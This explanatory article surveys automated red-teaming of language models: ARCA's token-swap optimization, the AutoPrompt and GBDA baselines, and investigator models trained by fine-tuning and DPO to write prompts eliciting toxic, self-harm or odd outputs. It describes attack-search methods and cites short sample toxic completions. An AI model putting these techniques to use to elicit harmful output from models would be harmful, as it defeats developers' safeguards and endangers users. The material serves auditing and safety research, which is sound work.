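# Finding rare language model behaviors with optimized prompts and trained investigator models

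## The problem of finding inputs that trigger a rare behavior

Behavior elicitation is the search for prompts that make a language model produce a specified behavior. The behavior may be harmful, such as encouraging a user to injure themselves, or just odd, such as answering an English question in Russian. Developers want to find such behaviors before release, but a model that behaves well on almost every input can still fail on inputs that nobody thought to try. Searching for harmful behaviors is a form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Researchers at UC Berkeley and at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have developed several methods to automate this search.

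The usual alternative is a fixed list of test prompts, but such lists soon stop finding failures in newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, examined a set of test conversations from February 2024 that checks, among other things, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models released within a year scored almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a second model to write new test prompts against each target, and the newer models still failed on some of these. With a few thousand queries, this approach reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks, while the fixed lists found few failures or none.

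### Prompts, responses and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The user's text is the prompt, *x*. To produce a response, *y*, software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The software can always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding), which gives each prompt one fixed response, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling), in which case the same prompt can give different responses.

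The probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier response tokens in view:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

These products shrink fast. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. So almost any particular long text is improbable, and what a tester usually cares about is the combined probability of all the responses that share some property. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability of a prompt: the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior. If *B(y)* = 1 marks the responses that show it,

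$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \sum_{y:\,B(y)=1} p(y \mid x)$$

The elicitation probability is a continuous number, so it can distinguish a prompt that rarely produces the behavior from one that never does. A single response shows only whether the behavior occurred that time. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have nonzero elicitation probabilities below 1 in 100, including some that the model refuses nearly every time.

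### The search as one formula

The model under examination is the target model. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they are throughout, and only the prompt changes. With a score *S(x, y)* that is high when the response shows the behavior, the search is

$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, S(x, y) \,\big]$$

The goal is to find the prompt whose responses have the highest average score. If the score *S* is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, this average is the elicitation probability.

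The score depends on the prompt as well as the response because many behaviors are strange only in context. For example, one objective in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) rewards French prompts that the target continues in English, whereas an English continuation of an English prompt would be of no interest.

There are two common ways to define success. In string elicitation, the target has to produce an exact piece of text, *y\**, and the expected score reduces to *p(y\* | x)*. In rubric elicitation, the response has to fit a description in ordinary language, called the rubric, and a second language model, the judge, scores how well it fits. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write each rubric as a question and the answer they want from the judge.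 One of their questions is whether a response supports the misconception that veins look blue because their blood lacks oxygen. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "yes".

The choice between an exact string and a rubric strongly affects the search. A tester with access to the target's token probabilities can compute *p(y\* | x)* exactly in a single pass of the model, even when it is tiny, so a string search can distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the string from one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. A rubric covers too many responses to enumerate, so the tester has to sample some and have the judge score them, which is slow and, for rare behaviors, mostly returns zeros. But an exact string is often a poor proxy for the behavior, because a target may be very unlikely to produce one particular sentence of dangerous advice and quite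 likely to give the same advice in other words.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all. The search is also a discrete optimization problem, because a token can be swapped for another but not adjusted by a small amount. The 2023 Berkeley method works on one prompt at a time by swapping its tokens. Later methods mostly rely on an investigator model, a language model trained to write prompts that make the target show a specified behavior. Because an investigator produces a distribution of prompts, Huang and colleagues restate the goal as finding a distribution whose samples succeed with high probability.

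### Why sampling alone fails

Suppose a tester already has a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that *n* independent responses include at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a batch of 64 responses this gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{64} \approx 0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. Roughly 156 batches out of 157 contain nothing. An even chance of seeing the behavior once takes about 6,900 responses, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. All of this is for a single prompt that the tester had some reason to suspect.

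The zeros also make it hard for any procedure to learn from its results. A prompt that triggers the behavior once in 10,000 responses is a hundred times better than one that triggers it once in a million, but with 64 responses each, both will almost certainly score zero, and the results won't show which is better. Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of Transluce, describes the same difficulty in a talk, saying that the reward for training an investigator is sparse when the behavior is very rare (Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*).

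Users run the same experiment on a much larger scale. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note in the forecasting study, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the chance of at least one bad response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If a behavior appears in one in a million responses on average, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a billion queries would produce it about 1,000 times.

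Searching for prompts that trigger a rare behavior is worthwhile only if some prompts trigger it more often than others. An average elicitation probability of one in a million could mean that every prompt has exactly that probability, in which case no prompt is better than any other. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 1% and the rest have zero. A tester who finds one of those 1% prompts will see the behavior in about 47% of batches of 64 responses. The forecasting study reports that risk is often concentrated in the prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities, which favors searching. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of unexpected behaviors in open-weight models, likewise lists some prompts on which a behavior appears in around 1% of responses and others on which it appears consistently.

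### Cost, realism and genuineness

A useful method should find the behavior with little compute, use prompts that a real user might write, and produce good evidence that the finding is genuine. Improving one of these tends to make another worse.

Huang and colleagues measure the effort a search takes by the number of distinct queries to the target. They count queries because this works both for methods that only read the target's probabilities and for methods that need complete responses. The count excludes the computing time of the search itself and the hours people spend reading results. Training an investigator takes a lot of effort, but the same investigator can then handle many behaviors with little extra work (amortized search), whereas a search that optimizes each prompt separately has to repeat the work every time.

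The easiest way to raise the score is often to drop any requirement that the prompt make sense, because a search that can use any sequence of tokens has many more chances to succeed. Li and colleagues point out that popular optimization methods often end in gibberish. They add a penalty for prompts that are improbable as text, which gives up some elicitation probability for readability. In *BLOOM WILT*, a post on a related auditing method, a single adjustable number sets how much plausibility to give up for more successful elicitation.

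Readable prompts can also be uninformative. If a prompt asks the target to repeat a sentence word for word, the target will usually comply, and this counts as a full success under string elicitation. But it shows only that the target follows instructions to repeat things.

A judge's mistakes matter more when the behavior is rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one innocent response in 1,000 and never misses a real case, and the behavior occurs in one response in 10,000. In an ordinary sample of 10,000 responses, it will flag about ten innocent ones and one real one, so about 90% of the apparent discoveries are false. A search does worse because it moves toward whatever the judge scores highly, including responses the judge scores wrongly. An early judge for self-harm in the WeirdChat project counted putting ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, and Chowdhury and colleagues write that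 automated searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit. They corrected their rubrics over several rounds in which people read and labeled transcripts, which takes time that a fully automatic method would save. Even careful readers may disagree about what counts, and Schwettmann notes that people find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

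Realistic prompts probably also make responses harder to judge. A prompt that demands a behavior outright tends to get a blatant response or a refusal, both easy to score, while an ordinary question tends to get a long, mostly reasonable answer with the behavior somewhere in the middle.

### What an unreadable prompt means to a developer

Two very different prompts could lead a target model to give the same instructions for self-injury. One is a string of unrelated word fragments. The other is a polite request for a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, which roughly matches a case in the WeirdChat catalog.

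Users won't type the string of fragments by accident. Finding it requires search software and, for many methods, access to the target's weights. The string is evidence that the target can produce the output and that an attacker could elicit it, which matters to developers worried about deliberate misuse. They can also defend against such strings fairly easily, because gibberish looks nothing like normal text. A filter that rejects very improbable inputs will stop much of it with little effect on honest users.

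A filter can't solve the problem of the polite request, because it would also block many harmless questions. The user did not ask to be harmed and had no reason to expect it. Other people will send similar messages, some of them while vulnerable, so the developer probably has to change the model itself. The wording may also help explain the failure, because someone can rewrite the request and drop one detail at a time to see which of them matters. Doing this with word fragments makes little sense.

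A prompt that someone might plausibly write may still be one that few people do. Schwettmann says that investigators learn the situations in which a behavior occurs, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. Because a search looks for the highest-scoring prompt, a high elicitation probability on that prompt doesn't tell us how often actual users would see the behavior.

### Who did the work

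Before any of these methods, in 2022, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to write prompts that led another to produce toxic completions, as measured by a classifier. The 2023 paper on discrete optimization came from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, with a co-author at Carnegie Mellon. Its first author, Erik Jones, later moved to Anthropic and co-led the forecasting study there.

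Steinhardt and Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's 2025 biography *Jacob Steinhardt*. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* lists him as chief executive and her as chief scientist. In their founding letter, the two argue that AI companies cannot be the primary arbiters of their own systems' safety because that role conflicts with their commercial interests. The tools they released at launch included an agent that searches for behaviors a user specifies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the lab received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, and nothing from AI developers as organizations.

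The 2025 investigator paper was a collaboration between this group and Stanford. Its first author, Xiang Lisa Li, is at Stanford, as are Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang. The other authors' affiliations include Transluce, MIT and Berkeley.

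## Searching for prompts one token at a time

In their 2023 paper on discrete optimization, Jones and colleagues treated auditing as a search over pairs of short texts, where one is a prompt and the other is a language model's output. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), starts from random tokens and improves the pair by swapping one token at a time. They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021 that continue whatever text they receive. Both are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from the success rates how well ARCA would work on a current chat model. Researchers were still using closely related methods as baselines in 2026.

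### The constrained problem and its relaxation

Let *f(x)* be the output that the target produces for prompt *x* under greedy decoding, cut off after a fixed number of tokens. The search is

$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \phi(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = y$$

The function *φ* is the auditing objective, a score that is high when the pair shows the behavior. For string elicitation, *φ* is 1 if *y* matches the required output and 0 otherwise. For French prompts with English outputs, *φ* is the sum of two scores, one for how French the prompt looks and one for how English the output looks. The constraint requires the target to produce *y* when it receives *x*. Without it, any harmless prompt paired with any offensive output could count as a discovery.

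This constraint makes the problem hard to optimize. Efficient search methods use gradients, which measure how the objective responds to small changes, and greedy decoding doesn't respond smoothly. A small change in the probabilities either leaves the most likely token where it was or replaces it with another. Jones and colleagues therefore drop the constraint and add a reward for outputs that the target finds likely:

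$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \phi(x, y) + \lambda \log p(y \mid x)$$

The number *λ* sets how much this likelihood counts. If *p(y | x)* is above one half, the original constraint must hold, because every token of the output also has a probability above one half and is therefore the greedy choice. The constraint often holds at much smaller values too. For example, if the output has three tokens and each is the target's top choice with a probability of 0.3, the constraint holds even though *p(y | x)* is 0.027. Because a small value doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds, ARCA runs the target and checks that *f(x)* = *y* before it returns a pair.

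If the search varies the output as well as the prompt, it can construct an output that shows the behavior and then look for a prompt that leads to it. Searching over prompts alone and scoring the target's outputs would be simpler, but those scores would provide little guidance when the behavior is rare.

A developer could also skip the search and use *φ* as a filter that blocks high-scoring outputs in deployment. Jones and colleagues argue that this doesn't replace an audit. A filter's false alarms affect real users, and some groups more than others, while false alarms in an audit only take time to read. A filter also lets through every bad output that *φ* scores too low, but an audit can still reveal the problem if *φ* scores some of the bad outputs correctly.

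### How ARCA chooses a swap

ARCA changes one token at a time and keeps the others fixed, a strategy called coordinate ascent. Testing every token at one position would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2, which is far too slow to repeat at every step. So ARCA ranks the whole vocabulary with a fast approximation and tests only the best few candidates.

The approximation depends on splitting the objective. For a candidate token *v* at position *i* of an *n*-token output, the objective is

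$$s_i(v) = \underbrace{\lambda \log p(y_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)}_{\text{exact term}} + \underbrace{\phi(x, y_{1:i-1}, v, y_{i+1:n}) + \lambda \log p(y_{i+1:n} \mid x, y_{1:i-1}, v)}_{\text{estimated term}}$$

where *y*₁:ᵢ₋₁ are the output tokens before the position and *y*ᵢ₊₁:ₙ are those after it. The exact term measures how likely the target is to produce the earlier tokens followed by *v*. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one run, so a single run gives this term for the entire vocabulary. The estimated term measures how *v* affects the behavior score and the probability of the tokens that come later. Computing it exactly would take a separate run for each candidate.

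To estimate it, ARCA uses the fact that each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding *e*ᵥ. Write *g(v)* for the estimated term. Its gradient at some token *vⱼ* gives a straight-line prediction of its value at any other token:

$$g(v) \approx g(v_j) + (e_v - e_{v_j})^\top \nabla g(v_j)$$

Only the product of *e*ᵥ with the gradient depends on the candidate, so the other terms don't affect the ranking. One matrix multiplication then scores every token in the vocabulary.

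Straight-line predictions get worse with distance, and a candidate's embedding may be far from *vⱼ*. ARCA therefore draws *k* random tokens, takes the gradient at each and averages the predictions:

$$\tilde{g}(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^\top \nabla g(v_j)$$

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and gives a better picture of the objective across the whole vocabulary. They used 32 random tokens, as many as they could reliably fit in memory. The full procedure is:

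1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens. If the task specifies the output, keep it fixed.
2. Go to the next position, starting with the prompt.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary by adding the exact term to the averaged estimate. Prompt positions have no exact term, because the basic objective doesn't include the probability of the prompt.
4. Keep the 32 tokens with the highest scores.
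5. Compute the full objective for each of the 32 and swap in the best one.
6. If the target now greedily produces *y* and *φ* is above a chosen threshold, return the pair. Otherwise go back to step 2.

ARCA stops after 50 passes through all the positions if it hasn't succeeded. The published pseudocode doesn't guarantee that the current token is on the shortlist, so a swap can lower the objective.

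### One update with invented numbers

Suppose the behavior is a French prompt with an English output. The output has two tokens. ARCA is updating the first, and the second is currently *city*. The vocabulary has five tokens, *λ* is 1, the shortlist holds two candidates, and the gradients come from two random tokens, A and B. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Probability after the prompt | Exact term | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average estimate | Exact term plus average |
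|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| a | 0.15 | −1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| city | 0.04 | −3.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| le | 0.50 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| ville | 0.11 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

The estimates leave out a constant that is the same for every candidate, so only the order in the last column matters. The shortlist is *a* and *the*. ARCA runs the target on both to compute the true value of the estimated term, which is −3.6 for *a* and −2.4 for *the*. The full objective is therefore −1.9 − 3.6 = −5.5 for *a* and −1.6 − 2.4 = −4.0 for *the*. ARCA swaps in *the*, although the approximation had ranked it second.

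With the gradient estimates alone, ARCA would have shortlisted *city* and *a* and never tried the best token. The exact term corrects this because the target is unlikely to start its output with *city*.

The search isn't finished. The target's most likely first token is still *le*, with a probability of 0.50, so greedy decoding would produce a French output and the constraint would fail. ARCA updates the second output token, then returns to the prompt and looks for swaps that make the English output more likely.

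### The baselines: AutoPrompt and GBDA

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two earlier optimizers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradient-guided swaps to draw factual knowledge out of models that fill in missing words. Like ARCA, AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary, makes a shortlist and evaluates it exactly. But it uses a single gradient, taken at the token currently in place, and has no exact term. This is a problem when the output can change, because the gradient at an output token reflects only that token's effect on later tokens, not how likely the target model is to produce it. At the last position, which has no later tokens, the likelihood part of the gradient is zero.

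GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), adjusts all the positions at once. It keeps a table Θ with a row for each position and a column for each token, and feeds the target soft mixtures of tokens so that gradients can reach the table. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how GBDA makes these mixtures with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth substitute for drawing a token at random. The weight of token *j* at position *i* is

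$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

where *g* is random noise and the temperature *T* controls how close the mixture is to a single token. At the end, Jones and colleagues took the most probable token in each row. A mixture that works well can turn into a sequence of real tokens that doesn't, which is probably one reason for GBDA's poor results. They did give it a fair chance, with six learning rates to choose from and eight parallel starts in each run.

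### Finding prompts for a fixed output

The simplest experiments fix the output and search for a prompt that leads to it. For toxic outputs, Jones and colleagues took 1.8 million comments on online articles and kept those that at least half of the annotators considered toxic. This left 68 comments of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three. Each optimizer got five attempts per output at every prompt length from two to eight tokens. The researchers banned prompts that shared a token with the output, including near-copies such as the same word with different capitals, because otherwise the search could succeed by getting the target model to repeat part of the prompt.

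ARCA beat both baselines in nearly every setting, though all three methods failed more than half the time on three-token outputs. Some of these outputs may not be the greedy continuation of any prompt, so the researchers also computed a normalized success rate, which counts only the outputs that at least one run of one optimizer produced. On GPT-2 with three-token outputs, this rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. It leaves out any possible outputs that all three optimizers missed, so 58% may overstate how often ARCA finds a prompt when one exists.

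The exact term makes no difference here because the output never changes. ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in this experiment comes from averaging the gradients.

The next test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Jones and colleagues ran it once with all tokens allowed and once with only lowercase tokens, because many nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalized words. The table gives success rates averaged over prompt lengths.

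| Target and allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

Some prompts reveal false or outdated associations. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. Others are strange, such as "Russia USPS chairman", which produced Ed Markey. The success rates count every prompt that produced the target name, so they don't measure how often the search found an error.

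### Searching for the prompt and the output together

An auditor often knows what kind of output to look for but not the exact words. Jones and colleagues tested this by searching for non-toxic prompts with toxic outputs:

$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(y_i)$$

Here *m* and *n* are the lengths of the prompt and the output, and *p*ₜₒₓ is the probability a classifier assigns to a token being toxic when given that token alone. The researchers did not use a neural classifier on the whole text because the optimizer found text that was misclassified as toxic. Scoring single tokens is cruder but takes very little compute, since ARCA can look up each candidate's score in a table.

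A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01 and at least one output token was above 0.5. ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models at every length tested, while AutoPrompt never found one. AutoPrompt failed because, without the exact term, it cannot identify which toxic tokens the target might produce at a given position.

To get more striking examples, Jones and colleagues started the prompts with a public figure's name followed by "is a" or "has a". GPT-2 completed many of them with sexual insults or false accusations of crimes. These examples were selected, and some are less surprising than the objective suggests, because several prompts already put a suggestive or criminal word next to the person's name, even though every token passes the toxicity test on its own.

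The scoring also produces false positives. The paper's appendix lists "metal body" as a toxic output, along with "black hole", which followed a prompt containing the word "quantum". Presumably a word in each phrase was scored as offensive because the scoring ignores neighboring words.

The researchers then looked for French or German prompts that GPT-2 continues in English, replacing the toxicity scores with a table of language scores. The prompt's tokens had to average above 0.5 for the source language, and the output's tokens had to average above 0.5 for English. Over 200 random starts, ARCA found some solutions at every length from two to six tokens, while AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often than on the toxicity task, perhaps because prompts that switch languages are harder to find.

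One of the French prompts was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". Jones and colleagues present such pairs as cases where an attribute of the text changes abruptly, but many of them have a more ordinary explanation. In some, GPT-2 was finishing an English word that starts with a French one, as when it continued "trop" with "ical cycl" and "par" with "allelism". Other prompts use words that exist in both languages, such as "latitude", "tenant" and "chef". These pairs satisfy the objective, but they are poor evidence that GPT-2 would answer a French speaker in English.

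### Trying the prompts on a larger model

ARCA needs the target's weights, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3. Jones and colleagues therefore took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments and sent them to GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. GPT-3 gave the same output as GPT-2 for 4% of them and the same first token for 50%. The researchers read GPT-3's outputs and judged 21% to be toxic.

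This suggests that some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. But the study is small and didn't test other prompts for comparison. The search didn't require these prompts to be harmless, and a random sample of GPT-2 prompts from the same task contains many insults and profanities. GPT-3 might have continued many insulting prompts with something toxic whether or not ARCA had optimized them, so the 21% doesn't show how much of the optimization transferred.

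### The fluency term

In the experiments with fixed outputs, the prompts were often gibberish. To make them more natural, Jones and colleagues fixed the opening words in some runs, for example to "She said", and added a fluency term to the objective:

$$\phi_{\text{fluency}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This term is the average log probability that the target gives to the prompt tokens after the first. It is close to zero for predictable text and strongly negative for random tokens. The term comes from GBDA, and the experiments with fixed outputs used weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

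The paper reports no success rates with the fluency term, so it's unclear how much the term lowers them. The closest measurement comes from the senator experiment, where restricting prompts to lowercase also ruled out many nonsensical ones. That restriction lowered ARCA's success rate by 17 percentage points on both models, and AutoPrompt's by 28 points on GPT-2 and 24 on GPT-J. The fluency term's effect could be larger or smaller, because it doesn't forbid any prompt outright but penalizes far more prompts than the lowercase restriction does.

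Many prompts remain nonsense even with the fluency term, partly because the search can accept a less fluent prompt if it makes the output more likely. Suppose the fluency weight is 0.5 and *λ* is 1. A swap that lowers the average log probability of the prompt by 2 lowers the objective by one point. If the same swap raises the log probability of the output by 3, the objective rises by two points overall, and ARCA makes the swap.

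Changing one token at a time is probably another cause. Getting from one sensible phrase to another often requires replacing several words together, because changing them one by one produces nonsense in between. The search starts from random tokens, so it may never reach a sensible phrase. GBDA's original task was easier because it altered words in news articles that were already readable. Even there, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* reports more nonsensical word combinations without the fluency constraint.

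Nonsense can also work better than sensible text. Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand that made a model classify movie reviews as positive or negative with 85.2% accuracy. AutoPrompt's best prompt for the same model added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review and reached 91.4%.

A better target model may make the prompts slightly more natural. With no fluency term, prompts found on GPT-J were more predictable to GPT-3 than prompts found on GPT-2, by 1.8 points of average log probability. If these are natural logarithms, each token was about six times as likely on average. Jones and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, but their random sample of GPT-J prompts still includes the unnatural phrases "it utterly computer" and "431 God freaking".

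Researchers still use much the same penalty. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compares several prompt optimizers, including GBDA, with and without a fluency loss, which is the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens under the model.

### Limits of the method

ARCA needs a model's gradients, so it can only search models with public weights or be used by developers on their own models. Jones and colleagues list auditing through an ordinary interface as an unsolved problem. Finding prompts on a smaller model and transferring them avoids the need for gradients from the target model in some cases, but the GPT-3 results show how much less effective the transferred prompts can be.

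The outputs are also very short. The toxic comments had at most three tokens, and the researchers had to choose the prompt and output lengths in advance in all the experiments. Three tokens are enough for an insult or a name but not for a paragraph of dangerous advice. For a longer output, the prompt would have to make the right token the most likely one at every position, and ARCA already failed on most three-token outputs.

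Later optimizers have improved on ARCA but still have difficulty with length. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published later in 2023, also uses a gradient to rank single-token swaps, then tests those ranked highly. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) credits ARCA as the first proposal to audit a language model by working backwards from its output, and reports that GCG later beat both ARCA and GBDA at detecting hidden triggers.

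The optimizer SODA searches for the exact prompt that produced an output. This is harder than finding any prompt that works, although SODA can use the target model's full token probabilities. On a model with 33 million parameters, it recovered 99.4% of random four-token prompts but only 13.6% of ten-token ones.

Optimized prompts can also be fragile. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites a finding by Cherepanova and Zou that changing individual tokens can degrade prompts made with GCG. A developer may learn about one particular string from such a prompt, but very little about similar inputs.

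ARCA also doesn't estimate how often a behavior occurs. A success means only that each token in the output is the target model's most likely next token, and the output's total probability may still be small. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't show that a behavior is absent, because the optimizer may have missed it. They also note that the method can't search for failures that a single prompt and output don't capture.

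The researchers acknowledged that a trained prompt writer, like the one Perez and colleagues built in 2022, produces more natural prompts, but argued that ARCA needs far less computation and is better at finding rare, specific behaviors. A successful ARCA search for a toxic comment took 2 to 12 seconds on average, depending on output length. But each new output requires a new search starting from random tokens.

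## Training a model to write the prompts

Li and colleagues move most of the search into training, so that one trained investigator model can write prompts for many behaviors. When Transluce launched in October 2024, it demonstrated a search agent whose targets included GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The paper followed in February 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that July. In most of its experiments, both the investigator and the target are versions of Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

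### Good prompts as a posterior distribution

A good prompt for a given response has to meet two conditions. The target must be likely to give that response, and the prompt must be something a person might plausibly write. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The likelihood *p(y | x)* is the quantity ARCA tries to raise. The prior *p(x)* is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Multiplying the two and dividing by *p(y)*, so that the results sum to one over all prompts, gives the posterior *p(x | y)*. Because *p(y)* is the same for every prompt, it doesn't affect their ranking. Li and colleagues take both the likelihood and the prior from the target model, *pₘ*.

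The prior strongly favors natural language. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.05 in a sensible 20-token prompt and 1 in 50,000 in a random string of the same length. The sensible prompt then has a prior probability of about 10^−26, and the random string about 10^−94. Even if the random string produced the response every time and the sensible prompt only once in a thousand tries, the posterior would favor the sensible prompt by a factor of about 10^65.

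Someone who could sample from this distribution would get readable prompts, and a variety of them. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible prompts, so Li and colleagues train an investigator, *p_θ(x | y)*, to approximate it. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid y)\big] + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(x)\big]$$

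where the averages run over responses *y* from some collection and prompts *x* that the investigator writes for them. The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's output, which is high when it writes many different prompts for the same response. The third rewards fluent prompts and does the same job as the fluency term in ARCA.

When both weights are 1, the three terms combine into

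$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\log p_m(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x \mid y)\,\|\,p_m(x \mid y)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The investigator can't change *pₘ(y)*, so the objective is highest when the investigator matches the posterior exactly.

The experiments use smaller weights. For any positive weights, the best possible investigator is

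$$p^*(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p_m(y \mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\; p_m(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$$

In the experiment on web text, *β₁* is 0.6 and *β₂* is 0.1, which raises the likelihood to the power 1.67 and the prior to the power 0.17. In the example above, the sensible prompt would still be more probable, but by a factor of about two million instead of 10^65. Training therefore steers the investigator toward a distorted posterior, which gives much more weight to eliciting the response and much less to the prompt's plausibility.

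### Stage one: learning from reversed pairs

It's easy to get a response from a prompt and hard to work out a prompt from a response. The first training stage uses the easy direction to create examples of the hard one. Li and colleagues take a large set of existing prompts, run the target on each with greedy decoding, and save the pairs. They then fine-tune the investigator to predict the prompt when it receives the response:

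$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid y)\big]$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the prompt and response swapped in each pair. The trained model already approximates a posterior over prompts given a response. If it fit the pairs perfectly, it would give the exact posterior for a target model that always gives its greedy response, with the prompt collection as the prior.

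The choice of collection therefore matters. For chat models, the main source was WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers kept the first message of each conversation if it was 128 to 1,024 characters long, and removed near-duplicates because a few users had contributed many similar prompts. This left 110,163 pairs. For comparison, they used about a million pairs based on UltraChat, a collection that a language model wrote.

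This stage teaches the investigator what sort of prompt leads the target to a given response, so its prompts are on the right subject. For a response about teaching strategies, for example, it writes prompts about education. But many of these prompts don't produce the response, especially when the response is unlike anything in the training pairs. On a set of harmful sentences, the SFT investigator succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

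### Stage two: preferring prompts that work

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the investigator on its own successes and failures. DPO trains a language model on pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. Developers usually base these pairs on human preferences between a chatbot's answers. This stage instead uses the target's token probabilities to determine which prompt is better, so no person has to compare the prompts.

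For each response *y*, the investigator writes several prompts, five in the web-text experiment. The researchers pair them up and compute *pₘ(y | x)* for each. The prompt with the higher likelihood is the winner, *x^w*, and the other is the loser, *x^l*. A frozen copy of the investigator from before the update serves as a reference, *p_ref*. Let *h(x)* be the change in a prompt's log probability from the reference to the current investigator:

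$$h(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)$$

The objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x^w) - h(x^l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The function *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before the update, the investigator equals the reference, so both values of *h* are zero and *σ* is 0.5. Training raises *σ* by making the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was under the reference.

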